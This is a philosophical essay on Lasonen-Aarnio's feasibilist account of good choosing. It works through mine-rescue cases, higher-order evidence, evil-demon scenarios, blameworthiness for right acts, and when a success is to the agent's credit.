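Lasonen-Aarnio thinks we can often judge people without identifying the exact disposition they exercised. We may not know whether the defier ignored the foreman out of stubbornness, a grudge or a hunch. But nobody in his position could be disposed to defy only false tips, so whatever led him to defy this one would also lead him to defy true ones. This reasoning is only as reliable as our knowledge of his situation. If he had smelled whisky on the foreman's breath, he could have been responding to a real sign that the tip was unreliable.

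Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that an act can come from a person's dispositions without being a habit. This is her reply to the worry that it is odd to talk about dispositions when someone makes a choice only once. For example, someone who normally avoids cold water might jump into an icy lake because of the company, a boisterous mood and some life-changing news. The jump still comes from dispositions she has, such as a willingness to try new things.

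The word "competent" is slightly misleading, because the best feasible disposition may not be likely to succeed. Lasonen-Aarnio describes a doctor in a war zone who has only one kind of antibiotic and gives it to a patient with an undiagnosed fever. The drug may well fail, but she has no better option. Conversely, a very reliable disposition can be a poor one. Suppose a mine floods on one day a year, and an inspector reports every morning, without checking the water gauge, that it is dry. His reports are almost always true, but he still falls short because he could easily have checked.

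This comparison with the alternatives distinguishes feasibilism from theories based on a person's competence to succeed. Ernest Sosa calls a performance adroit if it manifests a competence, such as an archer's ability to hit the target. This idea is hard to apply to the first mine, since blocking neither shaft is certain to fall short of the best result. To defend this choice, a feasibilist only has to show that every other feasible way of choosing is worse.

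The defier's case also suggests that someone can be blameworthy for a morally right act, though many philosophers assume that people can be blameworthy only for wrong ones. If the right act is the one that saves the most lives, the defier acted rightly, but he still seems blameworthy if he ignored the tip out of spite. Lasonen defends this kind of result in *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible*. One could avoid it by saying that the defier acted wrongly because he took a terrible risk, but that would mean giving up the objectivist standard for right acts, which feasibilists don't need to do.

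### How finely should we describe a disposition?

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, but they have trouble saying which process that was. This is known as the generality problem. Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, gives the example of someone who looks out of a window at night and sees a street lamp about fifty feet away. The belief is justified if the process is seeing large objects at fifty feet, which is reliable, but not if it is seeing things from fifty feet away at night, which is unreliable. We can't choose between these descriptions by first asking whether the belief is justified, because the theory was meant to answer that question.

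Siscoe argues that replacing processes with dispositions doesn't solve the problem. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it helps, because there is a fact about which dispositions a person has and exercises. She also counts only dispositions that make the people who have them really similar. Someone who trusts foremen and someone who avoids spiders both fit the description "trusts foremen or avoids spiders", but that doesn't give them a disposition in common. But she admits that a version of the problem returns when we decide which cases are relevant.

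We can see this by adding a detail to the foreman's tip. Suppose that in 100 normal cases the foreman speaks firmly in 90 and is right in 89 of them, and hesitates in the other 10 and is right in 6. Overall, he is still right in 95. A rescuer follows a hesitant tip that happens to be true. If the relevant cases are all those in which the foreman gives a tip, following it scores 9.5 and blocking neither scores 9. If they are only those in which he hesitates, following it scores 6 and blocking neither still scores 9. So she seems to have chosen well on the first description and badly on the second.

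This is less of a problem here than it is for reliabilists, because we compare her choice with the alternatives. If the rescuer can hear the hesitation, she could also follow firm tips and block neither shaft when the foreman hesitates. Over the 100 cases, this would save 89 × 10 + 10 × 9 = 980 miners, a score of 9.8, which is better than the 9.5 she would get by following every tip. So there was a better way for her to choose, whether we look at all the tips or only at the hesitant ones.

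This suggests a rule for how finely to divide the cases, though the rule isn't Lasonen-Aarnio's own. We should separate two kinds of case if the agent could have responded to the difference between them. We would then separate hesitant tips from firm ones, but not true tips from false ones.

The rescuer would also have to be able to combine the two responses. Lasonen-Aarnio's official view, which she usually simplifies, compares whole sets of dispositions for a type of situation, so the dispositions in a set must be feasible together, not just individually. If a person could be either trusting or sceptical, but couldn't switch between the two according to the foreman's tone, a score of 9.8 wouldn't be feasible for her.

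Siscoe uses an example to raise another difficulty. A patient has a brain lesion that makes him believe that he has a brain lesion. His doctor runs tests and mistakenly tells him that he doesn't have one, but he can't stop believing it. The belief is true whenever the lesion produces it, so it would get a perfect score if success is true belief. Yet it seems unjustified. Lasonen-Aarnio could say that the lesion causes the belief without engaging any of the patient's own dispositions, as when an outside force takes control of someone's mind. But the lesion is part of his brain, and he might have had it since birth. She has a better reply if success is knowledge, because the patient doesn't seem to *know* that he has a lesion.

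Siscoe also objects more generally that appealing to dispositions adds nothing. If a qualification such as "in normal circumstances" improves a theory of dispositions, a reliabilist could add the same qualification to a theory of processes. Lasonen-Aarnio allows that methods or rules could play the same role as dispositions, but she doubts that anyone can explain what makes a method or rule feasible. Siscoe criticizes earlier versions of her view and doesn't discuss the comparison with feasible alternatives. If he is right, feasibilists might need a different word for ways of choosing, but they could keep the procedure.

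### Which cases are normal?

The 95% reliability of the foreman's tip depends on which cases we count as normal. Suppose honest foremen are right 98% of the time and bribed foremen always name the wrong shaft. If bribery has a weight of 3%, the tip's weighted reliability is 0.97 × 98%, or about 95%, and the rescuer should follow it. If bribery has a weight of 10%, the reliability is 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%, and she should block neither shaft. The choice switches from following the tip to blocking neither shaft when the weight of bribery passes about 8%.

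Lasonen-Aarnio says that we have some initial grasp of which cases are normal, and that cases of undetectable illusion, for example, are not. She doesn't offer a full theory of normality, but she does insist that a case's relevance is different from its similarity to the actual case. If this foreman has been bribed, he lies in the cases most similar to the actual one, and following his tip would score 0 in all of them. But she thinks the actual case may deserve little or no weight if it is abnormal. This seems right if we want to know how well the rescuer chose, since otherwise the bribe would make her choice bad however sensible it was.

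The case is less clear if foremen in this district have taken bribes for years. Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that what is normal often depends on a person's kind of environment. Different weights may then apply to a rescuer who has spent her whole career among dishonest foremen than to a visitor who arrived this morning, so the visitor could choose well by following the same tip that the local rescuer ought to ignore.

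Siscoe argues that appealing to normal conditions fails because good sources can mislead us even in normal conditions. Julie reads in a reputable newspaper that striking "power poses" changes people's hormone levels. She reasonably believes it, but later studies fail to replicate the finding. If a belief is justified only when it would be true in normal conditions, hers isn't justified. This is a good objection to that requirement, but it doesn't affect a standard based on a weighted average. Foremen are wrong in 5% of normal cases too, and following their tips is still the best disposition. As long as trusting reputable newspapers does better than the alternatives over the relevant cases, Julie's false belief is a competent failure.

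Another worry, not taken from a published critic, is that evaluators could choose the weights to suit the verdict they want. After ten miners have drowned, they could easily think that anyone should have considered bribery. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it is good that our focus can change which cases are relevant. That may be true in ordinary conversation, where people can say what they have in mind, but it is a weakness in a rule for disciplining rescuers, who need to know in advance what the rule requires. A mine company could reduce the problem by using the past record of foremen's tips to set the weights before an accident happens.

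### Fatigue, prejudice and forgetting

Suppose the rescuer has been awake for thirty hours and doesn't notice the foreman hesitating. In that state, she may be unable to do better than follow every tip. She chose as well as she could if we accept her fatigue as a limit on what is feasible, but she fell short if we compare her with a rested person.

Lasonen-Aarnio takes the second view. She thinks the basic design of the human mind limits what is feasible, but distorting influences such as fatigue, prejudice and drugs usually don't. On her view, the tired rescuer may have an excellent excuse, but she didn't exercise a good disposition. This is plausible for prejudice. If a rescuer ignores the foreman's tip because she distrusts him for his race, we don't want to say that she did the best she could.

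Psychologists have found that some errors come from how the mind normally works. For example, people often judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although this can't be true. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't treat this as a limit on what is feasible, because people can sometimes notice the mistake and correct it. So a disposition to make an error can be typical of human beings and still fall short of the best feasible disposition.

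But this makes it harder to explain why we should treat forgetting differently from fatigue. In Another Mining Disaster, the rescuer has forgotten which of two options has the higher expected value, and should choose the safe third option. If we set her forgetfulness aside too, remembering would be feasible for her and she ought to choose the best option, so the case would lose its point. No published critic seems to have made this objection, but Lasonen-Aarnio needs an answer to it because her argument against perspectivism relies on the case.

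Lasonen-Aarnio could answer that even a rested and unprejudiced person would sometimes forget a figure from the night before. The forgetful rescuer also *knows* that she has forgotten, so she can choose the safe option. This seems a good reply for ordinary forgetting, but it doesn't give us a sharp line, because everyone also gets tired. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that the line depends partly on context and on what we expect of people. It makes sense to compare the tired rescuer with a rested one if we are assessing how well she chose. But if we are writing instructions for rescuers at the end of a thirty-hour shift, we should assume they will be tired and tell them to ask the foreman how sure he is.

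### Feasibility in political philosophy

Political philosophers also disagree about what makes something feasible. *The Concept of Feasibility* observes that people often reject moral and political proposals as infeasible. Southwood's *Feasibility* defends a "Feasibility Requirement" on central claims about politics.

Some philosophers say a proposal is feasible if people could achieve it without undue sacrifice. Others say it must be possible given certain facts about the world, such as human nature, and others say people must be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. Philosophers also disagree about whether feasibility comes in degrees, and whether an act is infeasible for someone who can't bring themselves to do it.

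Lasonen-Aarnio's account is closest to the possibility-based one, because she treats feasibility as a kind of possibility that allows for human cognitive limits. A cost-based account would fit her procedure less well. In Another Mining Disaster, the rescuer could stop and redo her calculation, but all the miners would die. We could call this option infeasible because of the deaths, but it is simpler to call it feasible and give it a score of 0. If a bad outcome could both lower an option's score and remove it from the list, we would risk counting it twice.

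The account based on trying faces a different problem. In the first mine, a rescuer who tries to save all ten miners has a 50% chance of succeeding, so saving them all might count as fairly feasible. But no feasible way of choosing would save all ten wherever they were. Political philosophers usually ask whether we could achieve a result, such as ending poverty, whereas feasibilists ask whether a person could have a disposition. It isn't obvious what it would mean for the rescuer to try to have a new disposition while the water is rising.

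### Can good results elsewhere excuse a bad choice?

Selim Berker objects that consequentialist theories of belief allow the wrong kinds of trade-off. They seem to imply that you ought to believe something against all your evidence if this would lead you to form enough true beliefs about other things.

Lasonen-Aarnio discusses an example from Sophie Horowitz. A woman is so afraid of spiders that she can't think clearly about anything when she believes some are nearby. She has plenty of evidence that some are nearby, but manages to believe that none are. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, and that staying calm lets her form ten true beliefs on other subjects. If we count those beliefs, her disposition to deny that there are spiders scores −2 + 10 = 8.

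Lasonen-Aarnio scores a disposition to form beliefs by how successful those beliefs are, and doesn't count their further effects. The woman's belief about the spiders is false, so it scores −2. The foreman's tip is also false, but the disposition to follow it scores well because that same disposition usually leads to success, not because it has good side effects.

This reply works well for beliefs, because whether a belief is true doesn't depend on what it causes. It works less well for choices. Suppose that whenever a rescue fails and ten miners drown, the mine company installs telephones that later save twenty people. If the value of a choice includes everyone it eventually saves, these are the scores for the foreman's tip:

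| Disposition | Value if the tip is true | Value if the tip is false | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tip | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Defy the tip | 20 | 10 | 19.5 |

The rescuer would choose best by defying the tip, which would probably drown the ten miners in front of her. A strict consequentialist might accept this. Others would leave the later lives out of the value function, or add a moral rule against sacrificing people. Lasonen-Aarnio's framework is compatible with all these responses because it leaves open what moral success is, so whether feasibilism allows such trade-offs depends on the moral theory we combine with it. Her reply to Berker therefore doesn't protect feasibilism from trade-offs in ethics. Neither she nor Berker discusses this further objection.

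We might also want to count further effects when we judge how people look for evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio describes an employer whose unconscious bias leads him to glance at a candidate's CV and miss a highly relevant degree. Given what he has read, he can reasonably believe that the candidate is unsuitable. But his way of reading CVs is much worse at producing knowledge than reading them properly, and we can criticise him for that. Similarly, we could criticise a rescuer who didn't ask the foreman anything before deciding to block neither shaft, even though blocking neither was the best choice on the evidence she had.

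### Is the problem one of access or feasibility?

Lasonen-Aarnio uses the term "access diagnosis" for the view that the rescuer in the first mine needs luck because she doesn't know where the miners are. Lasonen-Aarnio instead attributes the need for luck to the lack of a feasible way of choosing, but the two explanations usually apply to the same cases. If the rescuer could telephone the miners, she would know where they were and could choose based on their answer.

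But you can know something without being able to respond to it. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks you know you aren't in a computer simulation like the one in *The Matrix*. You still couldn't be disposed to believe this only when it was true, because you would also believe it inside the simulation.

It also seems possible to respond to a fact without knowing it. Suppose an old miner has hunches about where people are trapped, and these hunches are right 97% of the time because he unconsciously responds to the sound of the water. He has no idea that they are reliable. As far as he can tell, the people are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking neither has the highest expected value. But acting on his hunch scores 9.7 on average. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't give this example, but she mentions the possibility of good dispositions that bypass a person's perspective, and cites research on how unconscious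 processes guide complex behaviour.

A perspectivist could reply that the sound of the water is part of the old miner's evidence. If so, his evidence supports the hunch and the two views agree. If his evidence includes only what he could take into account by reasoning well, the two views probably disagree. Some people will prefer the perspectivist verdict in that case, because another rescuer could have an equally strong but worthless hunch and feel exactly the same. A feasibilist has to say that only the old miner would choose well by acting on his hunch.

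The two approaches also differ on Another Mining Disaster. If we hold fixed that the rescuer has forgotten her calculation and vary which of options A and B is better, A and B each score 5 and C scores 9. A feasibilist can therefore recommend C, but the standard of maximising expected value rules it out.

In a higher-stakes moral example from Lasonen-Aarnio, Bill is on his way to murder Beatrix's children, and she can stop him only by shooting him. In one version, she knows this. In another, she has the same experiences and the same true beliefs but doesn't know it, perhaps because the friend who warned her invented a story that happened to be true. This is a Gettier case, in which someone has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

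Suppose that what Beatrix ought to do depends on which facts she knows. If she knows what Bill is planning, she has a strong enough reason to kill him. But she may have only a weaker reason if she doesn't know, namely that he is *probably* planning it, and killing him may then be wrong. Yet no human being could be disposed to shoot in one case and not in the other. If Beatrix shoots Bill to protect her children, the same good disposition leads her to shoot him in both cases, and a feasibilist will judge her choice equally good in both.

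A perspectivist could avoid this particular result by making duties depend on evidence or experience instead of knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that there will still be pairs of cases in which the standard requires different acts but the agent can't respond to the difference. The best feasible disposition will then lead to the same act in both, and so to a competent failure in one of them.

She also argues that if lack of access were the real problem, it would be insoluble, because there are hardly any facts we always have access to. This argument is weaker, since the problem might *be* insoluble. She also assumes that feasibilists can do better, which depends on whether people can meet the feasibilist standard only by luck. The cases in which access and feasibility diverge support her better, but they are fairly unusual. In the first mine case and the case of the foreman's tip, a perspectivist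 who uses good evidence about how often foremen are right will make the same choice as a feasibilist.

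## Check the feasibility standard against hard cases

Feasibilists and perspectivists are most likely to disagree about people whose perspective misleads them about their own thinking. For example, someone can reason well but have strong evidence that they reasoned badly, or do the right thing from good motives while believing it is wrong. Evidence about the quality of one's own thinking is called higher-order evidence.

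### Rezi and the neuroscientists

Lasonen-Aarnio describes a medical resident, Rezi, who is working through hypothetical cases for practice. She carefully considers a patient's symptoms and test results and correctly concludes that the right treatment is 10 mg of a drug called Wellstrol. She knows that her constant lack of sleep causes rare "blips", in which she reaches a random conclusion by reasoning that seems perfectly sound to her. A team of neuroscientists monitoring her tells her that she has just had one. They are almost never wrong, but they are wrong this time. Rezi continues to believe that 10 mg of Wellstrol is the right treatment despite what they told her.

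Most epistemologists think Rezi deserves criticism for this, and many think she ought to suspend judgement. A feasibilist can agree, even though Rezi's original reasoning was excellent, because Lasonen-Aarnio judges how Rezi keeps her belief as well as how she formed it. Rezi can't detect blips, so she couldn't be disposed to ignore only the false warnings. Whatever leads her to ignore this warning would also lead her to ignore true ones, and she would then be left with a random diagnosis.

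Climbers check every knot for a similar reason. A climber who has tied a knot badly usually hasn't noticed, often because tiredness or altitude has already affected her judgement, so she can't reliably save time by checking only the bad ones.

We can also score the two ways of responding to a warning. Lasonen-Aarnio does this for Lobelia, who correctly works out from the evidence who committed a crime. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine then tells her, mistakenly, that a shortage of oxygen at high altitude has probably impaired her reasoning. Suppose again that a true belief is worth 1, a false one −2 and suspending judgement 0. Suppose also that unimpaired reasoning always leads to the truth in cases like this, and impaired reasoning does so one time in ten. These are the results of keeping the belief in 100 relevant cases:

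| How often the reasoning was impaired | True beliefs | False beliefs | Average score for keeping the belief | Score for suspending judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases in 100 | 19 | 81 | −1.43 | 0 |
| 10 cases in 100 | 91 | 9 | 0.73 | 0 |

If expert warnings like the friend's are right 90% of the time, Lobelia should suspend judgement. If the friend had said only that there was a 10% chance of impairment, Lobelia should have kept her belief. With these values, keeping it is better whenever fewer than a third of such beliefs are false. This is sensible, because there is always some chance that we have reasoned badly, and we can't suspend judgement about everything.

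Lasonen-Aarnio also claims, more controversially, that Lobelia may still *know* who committed the crime after ignoring the warning, because nothing is wrong with her mind and she can see what the evidence shows. Lobelia might work out that her friend is mistaken, since a shortage of oxygen would probably have led her to the wrong answer. But someone whose reasoning really was impaired could say the same thing just as confidently. Lasonen-Aarnio therefore calls such cases "unreasonable knowledge". Many epistemologists would say instead that the warning destroys Lobelia's knowledge, but they could still accept Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation of what is wrong with ignoring it.

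### Logan and Huckleberry Finn

Logan comes to believe something by a valid deduction. She then hears seemingly strong but misleading testimony that the rule she used can lead from truths to falsehoods. Valid reasoning is so deeply ingrained in her that she can't help using the rule, and she keeps her belief.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, a fugitive slave, escape. Huck believes he is doing wrong because he grew up among people who think so. Philosophers have discussed him at least since a 1974 article by Jonathan Bennett, and several consider his act praiseworthy, though some disagree.

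Lasonen-Aarnio approves of both. Logan's way of reasoning leads her from true premises to true conclusions in many other cases, and on Lasonen-Aarnio's reading of the novel, Huck's way of treating people leads him to do the right thing in many other cases. Their successes aren't flukes, even though each has reason to think something has gone wrong.

She thinks perspectivists will find it hard to approve of Logan while criticising Rezi. Each starts with a belief that her perspective supports, and then receives misleading testimony that her perspective never supported it. If this testimony makes it unreasonable for Rezi to keep her belief, it seems to do the same for Logan.

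### Can perspectivists separate the cases?

A perspectivist could accept that Logan is no more reasonable than Rezi. If all of a student's logic teachers told her that a rule was invalid, we would expect her to have some doubts. Perhaps Logan's inability to doubt the rule only excuses her. This view is reasonable for Logan but harder to accept for Huck, because it implies that he merely had an excuse for helping Jim.

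However, Huck's evidence may be better than his beliefs. Elizabeth Harman argues that false moral beliefs aren't justified if they come from ignorance of moral facts rather than of other facts. Huck has also spent a long time on a raft with Jim, and has plenty of evidence that Jim is a person like himself. A perspectivist who goes by evidence can therefore say that Huck did what his evidence supported. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that moral evidence can mislead us, just as other evidence can. She may be right in general, but Huck is a doubtful example. Perspectivists who go by people's actual beliefs can't appeal to Huck's evidence in this way, because his belief that he is doing wrong is part of his perspective.

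In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado gives a perspectivist explanation of why Rezi should be cautious. He argues that a warning about our own reasoning can deprive us of reasons we previously had. The patient's symptoms do support the dose Rezi chose, but once she has heard the neuroscientists, she can no longer properly rely on those symptoms as reasons for her conclusion. On his view, she therefore isn't ignoring good reasons when she gives up her belief, though she may seem to be.

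One could extend this explanation to Logan by saying that she grasps the rule so securely that the testimony doesn't deprive her of her reasons. But then which reasons she has would depend on what she can reliably do with them. That is close to what a feasibilist would say, so the two views would disagree much less.

### Is the difference really about feasibility?

Blips feel just like sound reasoning to Rezi, which is a reason to think she couldn't ignore only the false warnings. This limit follows from the description of her case and doesn't depend on what we think of her choice.

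Logan's case is less straightforward because we can describe her disposition either as reasoning validly, which leads to true conclusions, or as ignoring experts who say her reasoning is invalid, which usually leads to mistakes. Suppose experts are right nine times in ten when they tell ordinary people that a rule they have used is invalid. If all these people's situations are relevant, Logan should suspend judgement, for the same reason as Lobelia. If we consider only situations in which someone with Logan's logical ability hears such testimony, the experts are nearly always wrong and she should keep her belief.

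Logan's inability to stop using the rule isn't a good reason to approve of her. A stubborn version of Rezi might be equally unable to heed a warning, and we would still criticise her. Lasonen-Aarnio can explain why, because she bases feasibility on how human minds generally work, not on each person's peculiarities. But then we also have to set aside Logan's inability and compare her with someone who could suspend judgement after hearing the same testimony. If we approve of Logan, it must be because her way of reasoning is good.

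We could test this by asking what Logan would do if she had learned an invalid rule and experts corrected her. If she would give up the rule, something in her way of reasoning distinguishes good rules from bad ones, and we have a reason to treat her differently from Rezi. If she would cling to it, she is as obstinate as Rezi and has been lucky in the rules she learned. Similarly, we could ask whether Huck would help a violent man escape if he felt sorry for him.

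The answers to these questions don't depend on whether we like Logan or Huck. But Lasonen-Aarnio's short description of Logan doesn't settle how she would respond to a correct expert, and people who approve of her probably assume she would respond well. So feasibility explains the verdict on Rezi, while the verdict on Logan also depends on which cases we count as relevant.

### The deceived believer

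Rezi receives one false warning. In a more extreme case, almost everything a person believes about the world is false. Descartes imagined a demon that deceives us about everything we seem to see and remember, and asked how we could know that this isn't happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains that a newer version of the story is a problem for reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. In Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen's version, quoted in Miracchi's *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2015), a demon or malevolent scientist has made the victim's perception, memory and inference unreliable without her knowing it. Reliabilists would have to call her beliefs unjustified, yet she seems as reasonable as we are, since she thinks carefully and responds to her experiences just as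 we do.

Many philosophers conclude that justification depends only on a person's mental states, not counting those, such as knowledge, that require a belief to be true. Egeland (2018) defends this view, called mentalism, in *The demon that makes us go mental*. If mentalism is right, the victim's beliefs have the same justification as those of someone who isn't deceived, because the two have the same experiences.

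Suppose scientists kidnap a woman in her sleep and connect her brain to a computer. She wakes up seeming to see her bedroom and believes she is at home. Feasibilists can approve of her without accepting mentalism. Her way of forming beliefs leads to knowledge in normal cases, and no feasible way of forming them does better. Her false belief is therefore a competent failure, like the failure of a rescuer who follows a reliable foreman's false tip. She could believe the truth about her surroundings only by forming beliefs badly, for example by guessing. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the woman deserves praise, not merely an excuse, for at least some of her beliefs.

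Gerken (2017), in *The New Evil Demon and the Devil in the Details*, argues that we should distinguish massive deception from a single, local deception. The distinction matters because feasibilists judge people by what happens in normal cases. We can easily call the situation abnormal when someone sees one convincing imitation tree, but this is harder when scientists have deceived a woman every day since birth. If deception is normal for her, believing what she seems to see scores −2 in every normal case, while suspending judgement scores 0. A feasibilist must then conclude that she ought to suspend judgement about her surroundings, although she has no reason to suspect anything.

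We could avoid this by using the cases that are normal for us, in which trusting one's senses works well. But Lasonen-Aarnio, who ties what is normal to a person's kind of environment, also wants to approve of aliens whose ways of forming beliefs are good in their own strange world but would be terrible here. To approve of the lifelong victim as well, a feasibilist needs a reason to call her situation abnormal even for her, such as that her senses evolved in an environment where they worked. Mentalists don't need such a reason, because her mental states are the same as ours. This gives their view an advantage, at least for lifelong deception.

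### Can someone be blameworthy for doing the right thing?

If success depends on the facts and credit depends on the agent's way of choosing, then people can deserve praise for wrong acts and blame for right ones. These are examples on an objectivist standard of right action:

| | The act is right | The act is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent deserves praise** | Huck helps Jim escape | A rescuer follows a reliable foreman's false tip and blocks the wrong shaft |
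| **The agent deserves blame** | A rescuer defies the same tip out of spite and saves all ten miners | Ursula drives drunk and kills a child |

The example of the spiteful rescuer conflicts with the common assumption that Lasonen-Aarnio calls "Only Blameworthy for Wrongs". She gives an argument against this thesis:

1. Whether people deserve blame for an act depends partly on the quality of their will, meaning the concern or ill will towards others that the act shows.
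2. Whether an act is right depends at least partly on other things, such as whether it kills an innocent person or breaks a promise.
3. So someone can do the right thing out of ill will.
4. If they have no excuse, their ill will can make them blameworthy for doing it.

The first premise is a weak version of an idea from P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". It doesn't imply that everyone who shows ill will is blameworthy, and Lasonen-Aarnio allows that children and psychopaths may not be.

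She illustrates the argument with James, who can divert a runaway trolley from 500 trapped workers onto a man called Paul. James hates Paul and diverts the trolley only because he wants to see him die. With so many lives at stake, James is plausibly required to divert it, but he seems blameworthy for doing so. Perspectivists can't avoid this result by saying that he acted wrongly given his information, because he knows all the relevant facts.

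In another version, James believes a moral theory that forbids diverting the trolley, and he diverts it because he wants to do something wrong. Like Huck, he does the right thing while believing it is wrong. Michael Zimmerman thinks freely doing what you believe to be wrong is enough to make you blameworthy, so both would be blameworthy on his view. Lasonen-Aarnio blames only James. Her view seems more plausible, because Huck is trying to help a friend, while James is trying to do wrong.

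One defense of the thesis starts from the idea that when we blame people for an act, we usually think they should have done something else. James's only alternative was to let 500 people die. So perhaps he is blameworthy for hating Paul, or for acting out of hatred, but not for diverting the trolley.

Lasonen-Aarnio replies that if James can be blameworthy only for what is wrong, and he is blameworthy for his motive, then morality must forbid that motive. It would be arbitrary to forbid ill will only in cases like his, so morality would have to make general demands on our motives. These would sometimes conflict with its demands on our acts, and we couldn't meet both. In the case of Beatrix from the previous section, a good mother would shoot Bill even if her true belief about his plans fell short of knowledge. If shooting him is wrong when she doesn't know his plans, she can do the right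 thing only by caring too little about her children.

A defender could answer that the thesis applies only to acts. We can choose whether to divert a trolley, but we can't simply choose to stop hating someone, so it makes sense to blame James for his hatred without saying that he broke a moral rule by having it. This reply avoids the conflict and isn't arbitrary. But it concedes that people can be blameworthy without doing anything wrong, and the only remaining question is whether we blame them for their acts or their attitudes.

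The defence works less well for the spiteful rescuer, because we want to blame him for gambling with ten lives as well as for his spite. A perspectivist can say that he should have followed the foreman's tip, but an objectivist can't, because following it would have drowned all ten miners. So the best defence of the thesis uses a perspectivist standard of right action for reckless people and blames malicious people such as James for their motives. Someone who wants to keep an objectivist standard of right action has a much stronger reason to give up the thesis.

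### People who can't do better

Some people seem unable to choose well. Suppose a rescuer grew up in a closed community that taught him never to trust a foreman and never to stand by in an emergency. He can't bring himself to follow the foreman's tip or to leave both shafts open. He can only pick a shaft at random or, much worse, defy the tip.

If we count only what is feasible for him, picking at random is his best option, so he chooses well when he picks at random. This standard seems too lenient, since a rescuer who followed such tips would save almost twice as many miners. If he could only defy the tip, he would still count as choosing well, even though nearly everyone would drown.

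Lasonen-Aarnio avoids this result by judging people against what is feasible for human beings in general. She says that Lobelia might be blameless for ignoring the warning if she had learned dogmatic habits from a community that treated them as virtues, or if an impairment excused her, but her dispositions would still be bad. Likewise, the rescuer chooses badly even if his upbringing excuses him. To be blameworthy, people may also need to have acquired their dispositions in the right way. She suggests that dispositions caused by a psychiatric disorder, or sometimes by growing up in a closed fundamentalist community, may not meet this condition.

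This seems right, but it raises a problem for feasibilists, who criticise other standards because people can sometimes meet them only by luck. If feasibilists judge the rescuer against other people, he can't meet their standard at all. Even if he saved all ten miners by guessing correctly, he would still have chosen badly.

Lasonen-Aarnio has a partial answer, because she doesn't think the standard has to tell people what they are required to do. We can say that a colour-blind electrician sorted some wires badly without saying that he ought to have seen their colours. Similarly, we can say that the rescuer chose badly without accusing him of breaking a rule he couldn't follow. But this makes the standard less useful as advice to him. If he asked what to do, we should tell him to pick a shaft at random rather than defy the tip, or better, to let someone else decide.

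A bad upbringing also doesn't show that good dispositions are out of reach. Huck's neighbours taught him that helping a slave escape was wrong, yet he still treated Jim as a friend. His example makes it harder for his neighbours to say that nobody raised as they were could have chosen better, though it doesn't prove that all of them could have.

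## Decide whether a success is to the agent's credit

Suppose the foreman has no idea where the miners are but is too embarrassed to admit it, so he guesses shaft A and happens to be right. The rescuer follows his tip and saves all ten miners, which is the best possible result. She also chose in the best feasible way, since foremen are usually reliable and she couldn't tell that this one was guessing. Yet her success seems to be a fluke, so a good result from a good way of choosing isn't always to the agent's credit.

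Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes praising someone for what they did, such as prescribing a drug, from praising them for succeeding, such as by curing the patient. We can praise the rescuer for following the tip and still doubt that she deserves credit for saving all ten. To settle that doubt, we need an account of what makes a success lucky.

### Control, close possibilities and explanation

On the control account, a success is lucky if the agent didn't control it. On the modal account, which Duncan Pritchard defends, a success is lucky if the agent could easily have failed, meaning that they fail in some possible situations only slightly different from the actual one. On Lasonen-Aarnio's own account, a success isn't lucky if a robust generalisation connects the agent's way of acting with success, and that connection explains why the agent succeeded this time.

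We can compare the accounts using three cases. A five-year-old tries to bake a cake while her father corrects everything she does, taking ingredients out of the bowl and adding new ones. A skilled archer hits the target, though a gust of wind could easily have blown the arrow off course. A rescuer telephones the miners, learns which shaft they are in and blocks it. Intuitively, the archer and the rescuer deserve credit, but the child doesn't.

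| Case | Control | Close possibilities | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a diligent father | No credit | Credit | No credit |
| Archer who avoids a gust | Unclear | No credit | Credit |
| Rescuer with a telephone | Unclear | Depends on how easily the call could have failed | Credit |

The control account is right about the child, but the other two cases are unclear because we don't know how much control an agent needs to deserve credit. The archer doesn't control the wind, and the rescuer doesn't control whether the telephone works. If agents had to control everything their success depends on, nobody would deserve credit for anything, but if controlling their own movements is enough, the rescuer who blocks a shaft on a hunch deserves credit too. The account also works badly for beliefs. When the rescuer hears a miner say "We're in A", she doesn't decide to believe him, but it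 is no fluke that her belief is true.

The modal account is wrong about both the child and the archer. If the father is diligent enough, the cake is edible in every close possibility, however the child behaves, so the account gives her credit. Considering only possibilities in which she uses the same haphazard method wouldn't help, because her father would correct that too. The account denies the archer credit because her success was fragile. But the gust never came, and Ernest Sosa has long argued that such near misses don't reduce an archer's credit.

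### Woodward's theory and the penicillin patient

Lasonen-Aarnio bases her account on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. Suppose few people in a district catch Covid because most are vaccinated. An intervention changes whether a person is vaccinated, and can affect whether they catch the virus after exposure only through that change. The generalisation that vaccinated people don't catch the virus explains the low rate if it is invariant, meaning it would still hold under a range of these interventions and of changes in the background, such as what people believe about the vaccine or which other medicines they take.

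An invariant generalisation can have exceptions. For example, following a recipe is a good way to bake a cake even though it fails when the oven breaks. If a cause only makes its effect more likely, the invariant connection is between the cause and the probability of the effect.

To apply this to an agent, we replace the vaccine with the agent's way of acting and ask what would happen if the agent acted in the same way under different conditions, and what would happen if it acted differently. If the rescuer blocks whichever shaft the miners name, she saves all ten wherever they are. If she ignored them and guessed, she would save all ten only half the time. So her success depends on how she chose. But the child's father makes sure the cake is edible however she mixes the ingredients, so its edibility doesn't depend on her.

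The same child would deserve credit if she followed a simple recipe, measured the ingredients fairly accurately and asked an adult to use the oven, but not if she poured in ingredients at random and happened to match the recipe's quantities. In that case, "using the quantities in the recipe" wouldn't describe how she bakes.

A robust generalisation may still fail to explain a particular success. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines taking penicillin for a throat infection and recovering. Penicillin normally cures such infections, but this time it doesn't kill the bacteria. It tastes so bad that she reaches for another glass, which happens to contain a stronger antibiotic that does kill them. The penicillin caused her recovery, but only through its taste.

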